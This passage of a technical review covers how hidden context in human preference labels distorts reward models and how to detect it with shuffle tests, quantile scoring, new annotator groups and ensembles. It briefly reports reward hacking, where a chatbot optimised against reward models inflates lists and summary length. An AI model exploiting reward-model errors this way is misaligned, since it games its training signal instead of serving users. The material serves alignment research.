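For example, two groups might be equally large, with one choosing the shorter response 90% of the time and the other 10%. If an annotator picks the shorter response in the first two of three pairs and the longer one in the third, the probability of those labels is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 if she is in the first group and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 if she is in the second, so she is 90% likely to be in the first. A single label for the shorter response would also give 90%, but with only one label per annotator, the two groups would be hard to discover, because we could estimate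 only the overall split.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) argues against using several reward models because the developer must fix the groups in advance. A new user who fits none of these groups will get poor predictions until the developer collects more data and retrains. VPL is more flexible because *z* can take values between those of the users in its training data, though it may also fail for someone very different from all of them.

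*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* builds a set of reward models without knowing which annotator gave which label. It starts with a pool of random candidates and puts the preference pairs in a random order. It keeps only the candidates that agree with the label on the first pair, then filters those by the second pair, and so on until one candidate remains or the pairs run out. If every remaining candidate disagrees with a label, the method skips that pair. Repeating this with new random orders produces a varied set, because when two labels contradict each other, the one that comes first decides which candidates survive. The method then makes small random changes to the selected models and starts again.

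The paper proves that the best model for each group belongs to the set this procedure looks for, but only if the labels contain no noise. With real annotators, the procedure can keep a candidate model because it fits a labeling mistake. In a simulation with the same invented utility function Siththaranjan and colleagues used, the method recovered the preferences of both hidden groups. On HH-RLHF, the researchers measured only summary scores from the whole set, so that experiment doesn't show whether separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness emerged.

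### Reading the choices in context

Sun and colleagues give a transformer several of a user's choices as examples and have it predict her next one. The transformer can adapt to a new user without retraining or a separate encoder.

However, they prove that a simple transformer with one linear attention layer can't do this correctly for every user, even with unlimited examples. For example, suppose the two responses in every pair differ only by one unit of technical detail, and a user values each unit at θ. The transformer summarises her choices as the share of times she chose the more technical response minus the share of times she chose the other. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this difference is 0.46 for a user with θ = 1 and 0.91 for one with θ = 3. The transformer can only multiply it by a fixed number to estimate θ. If that number correctly turns 0.46 into 1, it turns 0.91 into about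 2 instead of 3. The model then predicts that the second user will choose the more technical response 88% of the time, when she actually does so 95% of the time.

The theorem by Sun and colleagues is narrower than their claim that this limits what anyone can learn from choices. The second user's 95% converts exactly to θ = 3 under the Bradley–Terry formula. Her choices therefore contain the information, and a network that could apply the right curve would recover it. Still, when they trained GPT-2 on simulated choices, its accuracy was 92.5% for users like those in training and 69.4% for a new kind of user.

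They record how long each choice takes, because people usually decide faster when their preference is strong. In the standard model of decision times they use, the average choice divided by twice the average time equals the difference in utility, which a linear layer can handle. With response times, GPT-2's accuracy for the new kind of user rose to 87.5%.

Sun and colleagues also used data from 42 real people who chose between pairs of foods. When the model received 16 choices from people left out of training, adding response times raised its accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. The gain may be smaller for chatbot responses, where an annotator spends much of her time reading. They acknowledge that response times may be hard to measure reliably.

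| Method | Data needed | Who made the choices in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Context written in the prompt | A recorded factor | Mostly GPT-4 Turbo, with some human data |
| VPL | Several choices from each user | Simulated users |
| Mixture of reward models | Several choices from each user, and the number of groups | Not tested in these comparisons |
| Pareto-optimal set | Preference pairs without annotator IDs | Simulated groups, and HH-RLHF |
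| In-context adaptation | Several choices from each user, ideally with response times | Simulated users, and 42 people choosing food |

### What a latent variable leaves unexplained

A latent variable can separate users without showing how they differ. In the VPL paper's plot of *z*, the points for two simulated users formed two clusters. The researchers knew what the clusters meant because they had created one user who valued helpfulness and another who valued honesty. With real annotators, two clusters might reflect a preference for short answers, different versions of the instructions or a habit of clicking on the left-hand response, and each needs a different remedy.

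The individual numbers in *z* have no fixed meaning either. If the starting distribution is a standard normal, as it usually is, the developer could rotate all the values of *z* and adjust the reward network to match without changing any prediction. An investigator therefore shouldn't expect one number to stand for expertise and another for politeness.

She can look for the cause by comparing the clusters with recorded information, such as dates and instruction versions, or by reading the pairs where the clusters disagree. Once she has a candidate factor and has recorded it for each pair, she can train one model with that factor and another with both the factor and *z*. If adding *z* no longer improves predictions for new pairs, the factor accounts for most of what *z* had captured. If it still does, the model needs some other context as well.

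A single *z* for each user also misses context that changes between her choices. A user may be an expert in chemistry and a beginner in cooking, and an encoder given only her chemistry choices would predict the wrong preferences for recipes. The same problem arises when she interprets an ambiguous request differently on different days.

### Testing whether the factor was the right one

To confirm a factor, the developer trains one reward model without it, one with it, and one with its values shuffled among the examples. She then compares their predictions on pairs left out of training. Shuffling preserves how often each value occurs but breaks its connection with the choices. The model with shuffled values has the same number of inputs and parameters as the model with the true values, so any advantage the second has over the first must come from the information in the factor.

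Suppose the company in the audit example collects new labels and randomly tells each annotator that the reader is a beginner or a specialist. As before, 85% of annotators choose the simpler response for a beginner and 20% choose it for a specialist, on the pairs where expertise matters. With plenty of training data, the three models would give roughly these results on new pairs of that kind:

| Measure on new pairs | Without expertise | With expertise | With shuffled expertise |
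|---|---|---|---|
| Average penalty (negative log-likelihood) | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Unexplained variance of a vote | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Correct predictions | 52.5% | 82.5% | 52.5% |

Unexplained variance falls by 42%, as the audit estimated using the law of total variance. The penalty falls by 0.23 per pair, so the model's typical probability for the annotator's choice rises from 50% to 63%.

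The overall gain is much smaller because expertise matters for only about 14% of the company's pairs. In a test set of 2,000 pairs, about 288 would be affected, and the average gain over the whole set would be 0.033 with a standard error of 0.005. The developer should therefore report the gain for the affected pairs separately. She should also shuffle the factor more than once. An irrelevant factor would have a 1 in 20 chance of beating all of 19 independent shuffles.

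A better fit to the training data proves little, because any extra input lets a model fit some noise. Suppose a model learns one number for each of 1,000 annotators, such as how much she likes long responses, from a total of 10,000 labels. A standard result in statistics is that each useless number reduces the total training penalty by about 0.5. Shuffled annotator IDs would therefore improve the fit by about 1,000 / (2 × 10,000) = 0.05 per label, which is more than the real gain of 0.033 from expertise. On new labels, the same numbers would make predictions worse by about 0.05.

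A fall in the predicted spread is also weak evidence, because annotators' choices don't determine the scale of the spread. Before retraining, a model might give two responses means of 1 and 0, each with a variance of 5. After retraining, it might give them means of 0.45 and 0, each with a variance of 1. The average variance falls by 80%, but both models predict that 62% of annotators will prefer the first response.

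Adding context makes this problem worse, because the scale can now differ between contexts as well as between prompts. In VPL, different values of *z* produced rewards on very different scales. VPL therefore replaced each reward with the response's average probability of beating other responses for that user, which always lies between 0 and 1. The test above avoids the problem because it uses the variance of a vote, and a vote is always 0 or 1.

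### Factors that pass the test for the wrong reason

Shuffling individual labels isn't enough when the factor never changes for a given annotator. Suppose 20 annotators label all the data and the developer adds a meaningless factor, such as whether each annotator was born on an even date. By chance, the two groups will have somewhat different tastes, so the factor will improve predictions for new pairs that the same people judge. Shuffling it label by label would remove this improvement, so the factor would look important. The developer should instead shuffle the values between whole annotators, and test the model on annotators who weren't in the training data.

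Added context may improve predictions only because another factor changed at the same time. If a company revised its instructions the same week it hired new annotators, knowing the instruction version would improve predictions even if only the annotators' tastes mattered. To separate the two effects, the company could compare labels from people who worked under both versions, or randomly assign the old and new instructions within a fresh group of annotators.

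A factor can also reveal which response the annotator chose. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 write a likely context for each of 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena. When GPT-4 saw only the prompt and the two responses, the context raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which response the user had chosen, accuracy rose to 90.9%. After seeing that the shorter response won, GPT-4 could write that the user wanted a short answer. This context would easily give higher accuracy than a shuffled version, although it may not describe the user correctly. The developer should therefore record the factor before the annotator makes her choice.

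### Scoring responses by a low quantile

If the developer can't identify or record the missing context, she can use the spread itself to make the reward model more cautious. Instead of scoring a response by the mean of its predicted distribution, she uses a low quantile, which is a value that only a small share of the distribution falls below. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the quantile at q is

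μ + Φ⁻¹(q) × σ

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Φ used earlier. At q = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(q) is −2.33. The full answer to a dangerous question in the earlier example had a mean of 0 and a variance of 5, so it scores −5.2. The dull response had the same mean and a variance of 1, so it scores −2.3 and wins.

The free scale of the variance matters less here. If the model multiplies all the means and standard deviations for one prompt by the same positive factor, the quantiles scale by that factor too and the responses keep their order. The ranking can still be wrong if the data doesn't show which response has the wider spread.

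Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this in 2023 on prompts that other researchers had designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. Each prompt came with a safe and an unsafe response, and they measured how often a reward model scored the unsafe one higher. The Pareto-optimal paper later reported results for its own method on the same measures. All the models in this table trained on both objectives:

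| Reward model | Scored by | Preferred the unsafe response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL | 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |
| Pareto-optimal set | Mean of the set | 17.6% | 66.1% |
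| Pareto-optimal set | 10% quantile of the set | 15.0% | 65.7% |

Categorical DPL scored by its 1% quantile preferred the unsafe response about half as often as the ordinary model and was 2 points less accurate on helpfulness. Both versions of DPL did worse than the ordinary model when scored by their means, so the improvement came from using the quantile. Knowing the objective would help more with safety, since a model trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the unsafe response in 3.7% of cases. However, its accuracy on helpfulness was 49.5%, so a developer would have to combine it with a helpfulness model.

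In the 2026 experiment described earlier, Fang and colleagues used low quantiles to choose among responses that a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, wrote to 500 general prompts. UltraRM-13b rated the chosen responses higher, so Fang and colleagues conclude that penalising uncertainty makes selection more reliable. But UltraRM-13b gives each response a single score, so its ratings can't show whether the chosen responses suited a minority of users less well.

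The main objection to low quantiles is that they penalise anything people disagree about, whether or not it is harmful. In the Pell Grant example, including the grant information has an expected utility of +1.2 but a 1% quantile of −1, so the chatbot would leave it out. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance would make this worse, since its 1% quantile is −9. The method can also let a small group overrule almost everyone else. If 98% of users value a response at +1 and 2% value it at −5, its 1% quantile is −5.

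Siththaranjan and colleagues intend the penalty to apply wherever hidden context may have affected the data. They argue that the method is useful because it works even when nobody recorded the context, for example when annotators interpreted the instructions differently. The Pareto-optimal paper defends low quantiles as fairer, since they stop a system from sacrificing one group's values to satisfy another's. These arguments are persuasive when a response could seriously harm someone, because withholding it then does much less harm than giving it. They don't apply to the Pell Grant case, where the harm comes from leaving the information out.

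A developer could therefore limit low quantiles to prompts where an audit has found disputes about safety, and use the mean elsewhere. She should also try several quantiles, because the 1% quantile depends on the extreme tail of the predicted distribution, where the model has the least data. Where she can record the context, she doesn't need the penalty. A chatbot that knows students' family incomes can mention the grant to those who need it, whereas using a low quantile would keep it from mentioning the grant to anyone.

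## Checking the data that was not flagged

Scoring responses by a low quantile makes a reward model more cautious only where its predicted spread is wide. But hidden context can change which response is better without widening the spread. By the law of total variance, a missing factor adds to a response's variance only if it varies among the cases that the model treats as alike and the average score varies with it. It adds nothing if the prompt reveals the factor, or if the factor is the same for every annotator. The unflagged data therefore needs checks that don't use the spread.

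### Context that the prompt predicts

Suppose a company collects labels from people who write their own questions. Clinicians ask all the questions about drug interactions, and patients ask all the questions about colds. A technical answer is worth +2 on average to a clinician and −2 to a patient, while a plain answer is worth 0 to both. The variance around each average is 1.

The reward model isn't given information about who is asking. It still learns a mean reward of +2 for technical answers about drug interactions and −2 for technical answers about colds, with a variance of 1 in both cases, so no response looks unusual. If clinicians and patients had judged every question in equal numbers, the variance for technical answers would have been 5.

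After the release, patients also start asking about drug interactions, and soon ask 30% of those questions. The model still predicts that 92% of people will prefer the technical answer, because Φ(2/√2) = 0.92. Only 8% of the patients do, so the true overall share is 67%. The true variance of the technical answer's value has risen to 1 + 16 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 4.4, but the model still outputs a variance of 1.

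*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) analyses this problem as confounding, which in causal inference means that some factor affects both the treatment people receive and the outcome. Here the treatment is a prompt with two responses, and the outcome is the label. A person's expertise affects both, because it influences what she asks and which answer she prefers.

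According to Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, a developer can safely generalise from the labels if, among other conditions, no unrecorded factor links annotators to prompts. If such a factor exists, the developer has to record it, and annotators with each value of the factor must have some chance of judging every kind of prompt and response. The second requirement is called overlap, and the company's data has none. They add that when prompts are assigned to annotators at random, differences between annotators increase the variance instead of confounding the labels. A detector can find this extra spread, so random assignment makes it possible to detect a factor that would otherwise be a hidden confounder.

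HH-RLHF has the same structure, since its original prompts largely reveal the labelling objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the relabelled version from Siththaranjan and colleagues to vary the strength of this link. Each training set had 30,000 examples, and they changed only the share whose objective matched the prompt type. All their models received the objective as an input. The plain model added it to the other inputs. The adversarial model had a separate output for each objective, and its training discouraged internal features from which another network could predict the objective.

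| Training labels that match the prompt type | Plain model, matching test pairs | Plain model, mismatched test pairs | Adversarial model, matching test pairs | Adversarial model, mismatched test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 62.5% | 58.4% | 67.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

With a perfect link, both models scored highest on the usual pairs but did little better than guessing once the link broke. Conditioning on the objective didn't help, because neither model had been trained on a harmlessness label for an ordinary question or a helpfulness label for a dangerous one. The adversarial design helped when the training data included at least a few mismatched examples, but it couldn't make up for having none. Part of the drop may be due to a change of labeller, since GPT-3.5 produced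 all the mismatched labels and a model trained without them had no examples of its labelling.

To check for this kind of context, the investigator collects labels on prompts that break the usual link. In the example, she would ask 20 patients to compare answers about drug interactions. The model predicts that about 18 of them will choose the technical answer, but only about two will. She would run this test only if she already suspected that expertise mattered. If she has no particular trait in mind, she can assign a sample of prompts to annotators at random, which breaks the link with every annotator trait at once. But an annotator who judges someone else's question has to guess what that person wanted. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also suggest asking annotators for short reasons, which could reveal the objective behind a choice.

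Models can fail in a similar way when two qualities of a response usually occur together. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar computed labels from a fixed formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and following instructions at three quarters, so there was no disagreement to detect apart from ties. As they raised the correlation between the two qualities from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on similar pairs barely changed (69.3% to 67.6%), but accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8% on pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. If the qualities are normally distributed, such pairs make up half of the data at a correlation of 0 but only 14% at 0.9, so the model has few chances to learn which quality matters more. This failure also leaves no spread, although it doesn't involve hidden context, because both qualities are visible in the response.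 Writing pairs that differ in only one quality would expose it.

### A bias that every annotator shares

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) describes an early example. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons between summaries of articles, but the model they trained learned to copy the articles' opening sentences. They attributed this to labellers under time pressure, who preferred copied text because copying was a quick sign of accuracy.

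Time pressure is hidden context because it affects labellers' choices but isn't included in the reward model's input. If every labeller is in a hurry, though, the time pressure doesn't vary, and the labellers agree with one another. Repeating the question wouldn't reveal it, because a hurried labeller gives the same answer twice.

The investigator can find such a bias by changing the working conditions or instructions for a random half of the annotators. For example, she could give one group the usual time and pay the other to check each summary against the article. If 80% of the first group and 40% of the second choose the copied summary, 50 labels from each group are enough to detect the difference, because it is 40 points with a standard error of 9. She should use unflagged pairs for this test, because a bias that all annotators share will make the reward models agree on many pairs.

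The spread also does not reflect the preferences of groups that the company never sampled. If the annotators all live in the United States, they may all prefer a response that tells a user to call 911 over one that first asks which country she is in. The model will give the first response a high mean and a narrow spread, although 911 is the wrong number for a user in Japan, where people call 110 for the police and 119 for an ambulance.

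The investigator can check the unflagged data by recruiting people from the missing group. To decide whom to recruit, she can compare what the company knows about its annotators and its users, such as their countries, languages and ages. A small panel from the new group then judges a random sample of unflagged pairs. If the panel's majority reverses none of the original preferences in a sample of 300 pairs, she can be 95% confident that it would reverse at most 1% of the unflagged data. That figure applies only to the group she recruited.

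### A group too small to widen the spread

A small minority's preferences can be in the data and still produce almost no spread. For example, one of two versions of a recipe might include a warning about nuts. Suppose 98% of annotators always choose the shorter version, and the 2% with an allergy always choose the one with the warning. In the notation of Saravanan and colleagues, the average preference μ is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and the persistent disagreement τ is 1 − 0.96², or about 0.08, compared with 1 for an even split between settled opinions. This is below the threshold of 0.15 from their synthetic test, so a developer using that threshold would treat the minority's votes as random error.

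A group of four annotators will include nobody with an allergy 92% of the time, since 0.98⁴ = 0.92. To have a 95% chance of including at least one such person, the company would need 149 annotators for the pair.

As in the Pell Grant example, none of these numbers depends on how much the choice matters to the minority. Suppose leaving out the warning is worth +1 to most people. If it is worth −1 to people with an allergy, the variance of its value is 0.08. If it is worth −100 to them, the variance is 200 and the expected value is −1.02, so the shorter recipe is the worse choice. The votes are 98 to 2 in both cases, so a distributional reward model trained on them cannot recover the difference.

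If the investigator can name the group, she should recruit its members directly instead of adding more of the usual annotators. Ten people with allergies would settle the question about the recipe. She should also ask them how serious the wrong choice would be, because their votes don't show it.

Finding a group that nobody has thought of is harder, but annotator IDs help. A single dissenting vote on a recipe looks like a slip, but an annotator who dissents on nearly every recipe with nuts and agrees with everyone else about the rest probably has a reason. The investigator can look for annotators whose dissenting votes concentrate on one topic and ask them why.

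### Factors that affect both responses equally

Comparisons can't reveal a factor that changes the rewards of both responses by the same amount. For example, a user asks for heartburn remedies without mentioning that she also has chest pain. Two responses list remedies and would normally have rewards of 3 and 2. The chest pain lowers both rewards by 5, to −2 and −3, because any list of remedies may delay a call for help. The difference is 1 in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts a 73% preference for the first response with or without the chest pain.

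This does no harm if the chatbot only has to choose between these two responses. It matters if the developer uses the score to decide whether the chatbot should answer at all, or compares scores between prompts to find where the chatbot performs badly. A milder example is a strict annotator who would take two points off every response, which would make her ratings lower than other people's without changing which response she chooses.

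Ratings of single responses expose such a factor. The investigator tells some annotators about the chest pain and asks each one whether the response is good enough to send. Both responses would pass with annotators who don't know about the pain and fail with those who do. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as judgements of factual accuracy, don't have the constant for each prompt that training on comparisons leaves undetermined.

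She can also add a third response that the factor affects differently, such as one that advises anyone with chest pain to call an ambulance, so that the factor changes the comparisons as well. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that features of a prompt rarely affect all responses equally. For instance, the best length is shorter for a summary than for a story, so the type of task changes which response wins. Exact cancellation is therefore most likely when the two responses are very similar, as they often are when one chatbot wrote both.

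### Disagreement lost before training

Sometimes annotators disagreed, but their disagreement never reached the reward model. Zhang and colleagues note that developers usually combine the labels on each pair by majority vote. If people split 80–20 on a certain kind of pair, the majority vote favours the more popular response on 94% of pairs with five annotators each, and on 98% with nine. Using more annotators per pair therefore leaves less disagreement in the training data. The 2% group from the recipe example would win a vote among five annotators on about one pair in 13,000.

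Aggregating labels also pushes the win probabilities from ordinary reward models further from 50%. On MultiPref pairs with an agreed winner, Zhang and colleagues' Bradley–Terry model gave the higher-scoring response an average win probability of 79% when they trained it on majority labels and 67% when they trained it on every label.

Filtering removes disputed items. The public release of HelpSteer2, which left out pairs with high disagreement, had about 10,000 samples instead of 12,000. If all the missing pairs were diverging ones, the share of diverging pairs fell from 24% in the full data to about 9% in the public release. Someone training a distributional model on that release could easily conclude that annotators rarely disagree strongly.

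Developers who use AI judges face the same risk. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a method that trains language models on scores from several judges and drops the responses on which the judges disagree most. The researchers warn that this filter could remove responses in which only one judge correctly detected a safety problem.

Before trusting a narrow spread, an investigator should find out how the company made the data set. If the company kept the individual votes and the removed items, she can measure disagreement on them and retrain the reward models on everything. If it didn't, she can buy five new labels for each of a few hundred random prompts, including prompts from before the filter. Widespread disagreement in the new labels would mean that the narrow spread came from how the data was processed.

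### Ensembles whose members share an error

An ensemble can't fill these gaps just because it contains several models. Its members usually learn from the same labels, so they all learn a bias that the annotators share. They can also share errors that don't come from the annotators.

Gleave and Irving found early evidence of this problem in 2022. They made ensembles by fine-tuning copies of one language model on comparisons of summaries, then measured each ensemble's error against a model whose predictions served as the correct answers. The rank correlation between ensemble spread and error was at most 0.36. Using ensemble spread to choose which comparisons to label worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same model.

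A year later, Eisenstein and colleagues tested this suspicion by training five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuning each one into five reward models. When they used the reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries, ensembles whose members had different starting models won 90% of comparisons with a baseline. Ensembles whose members shared a starting model won 87.3%, and single reward models won 85.3%.

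Even the more varied ensembles shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot to score highly, the share of its answers with lists rose to about 50%, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length. All the members gave these outputs high scores, so their spread did little to reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

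More recently, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) traced some of the shared errors to the underlying language model. The study examined ten leading reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every possible answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. Models based on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and those based on Gemma to words about relationships. In one case, two reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one based on Llama ranked variations of "Freedom" first and the one based on Gemma ranked variations of "Love" first. The difference persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. The members of an ensemble based only on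 Llama would share the Llama bias and could agree closely despite it. Many of the methods that *RewardUQ* reviews have this weakness, because they attach several small networks or adapters to one language model.

Mixing model families helps, but less than it would if the models' errors were independent. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared the errors of 17 models that answer questions about images. The average correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. The paper estimates that the 17 models together provide less information than three independent voters would. Reward models may differ, but they also tend to share training data.

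Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why no calculation on the scores alone can solve the problem. In their simplest model, each of J judges makes an error with a part *c* that all of them share and a part *u* of its own. Then

Variance of the average judge's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean. With five judges, a shared variance of 4 and an individual variance of 0.25 give a disagreement of only 0.2, but the average score has an error variance of 4.05. If the shared variance is 0 and the individual variance is 4, disagreement rises to 3.2 and the error variance falls to 0.8. The ensemble that agrees more is about five times worse.

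The shared part also can't be estimated from the scores. If all five judges give a response a 7, its true quality could be 7, or it could be 4 with a shared error of 3. Afrin and Shihab conclude that an investigator needs an outside measure of quality, but any random error in that measure looks the same as an error that the judges share. They therefore recommend two measures with unrelated errors, such as an automatic test of correctness and a separate judge. For questions of taste or values, where no automatic test exists, two separately recruited groups of people could serve as the two measures if they don't share a bias.

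Disagreement among models is still useful for deciding what to check first. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied ensembles of language models that simulate users' answers. Disagreement among the models predicted, with an AUROC of 0.87, which estimated contrasts were invalid. Referring the most disputed contrasts to people reduced the share of contradicted results among the rest. But about half of the rest remained unresolved at every cut-off, so agreement among the models did not show that they were valid.

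### Testing on deployment data

A developer can only guess which links between prompts and users will no longer hold after release. She should therefore collect preferences from real users on the prompts they send, and compare the reward model's accuracy on these preferences with its accuracy on the original test set.

An overall average may hide the problem. In the first example, accuracy on questions about drug interactions fell from 92% to 67%. If one question in ten is about drug interactions and accuracy elsewhere stays at 92%, overall accuracy falls by only 2.5 points. With 200 labelled conversations, the standard error is about 2 points, so the developer could easily miss the fall. If she instead labelled 200 conversations about drug interactions, the drop would be 25 points, with a standard error of about 3. She should sample each type of prompt and each group of users separately,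 and repeat the test as the users change.

Such a test has its own gaps, because users who give feedback may differ from those who don't, and a user who received the wrong emergency number may never report it. The other checks have limits too:

| Check | Hidden context it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that break the usual link | Context that the prompt predicts | Links that nobody thought to break, unless annotators receive prompts at random |
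| Changed instructions or working conditions | Habits that all the annotators share | Biases that persist under both versions |
| New annotator groups | Groups that are absent or very small | Groups that nobody thought to recruit |
| Ratings of single responses | Factors that affect both responses equally | Factors that the raters don't know about either |
| Individual votes and removed items | Disagreement lost through voting or filtering | Votes that nobody kept |
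| Preferences from real users | Changes in who asks what after release | Harm that users don't notice or report |
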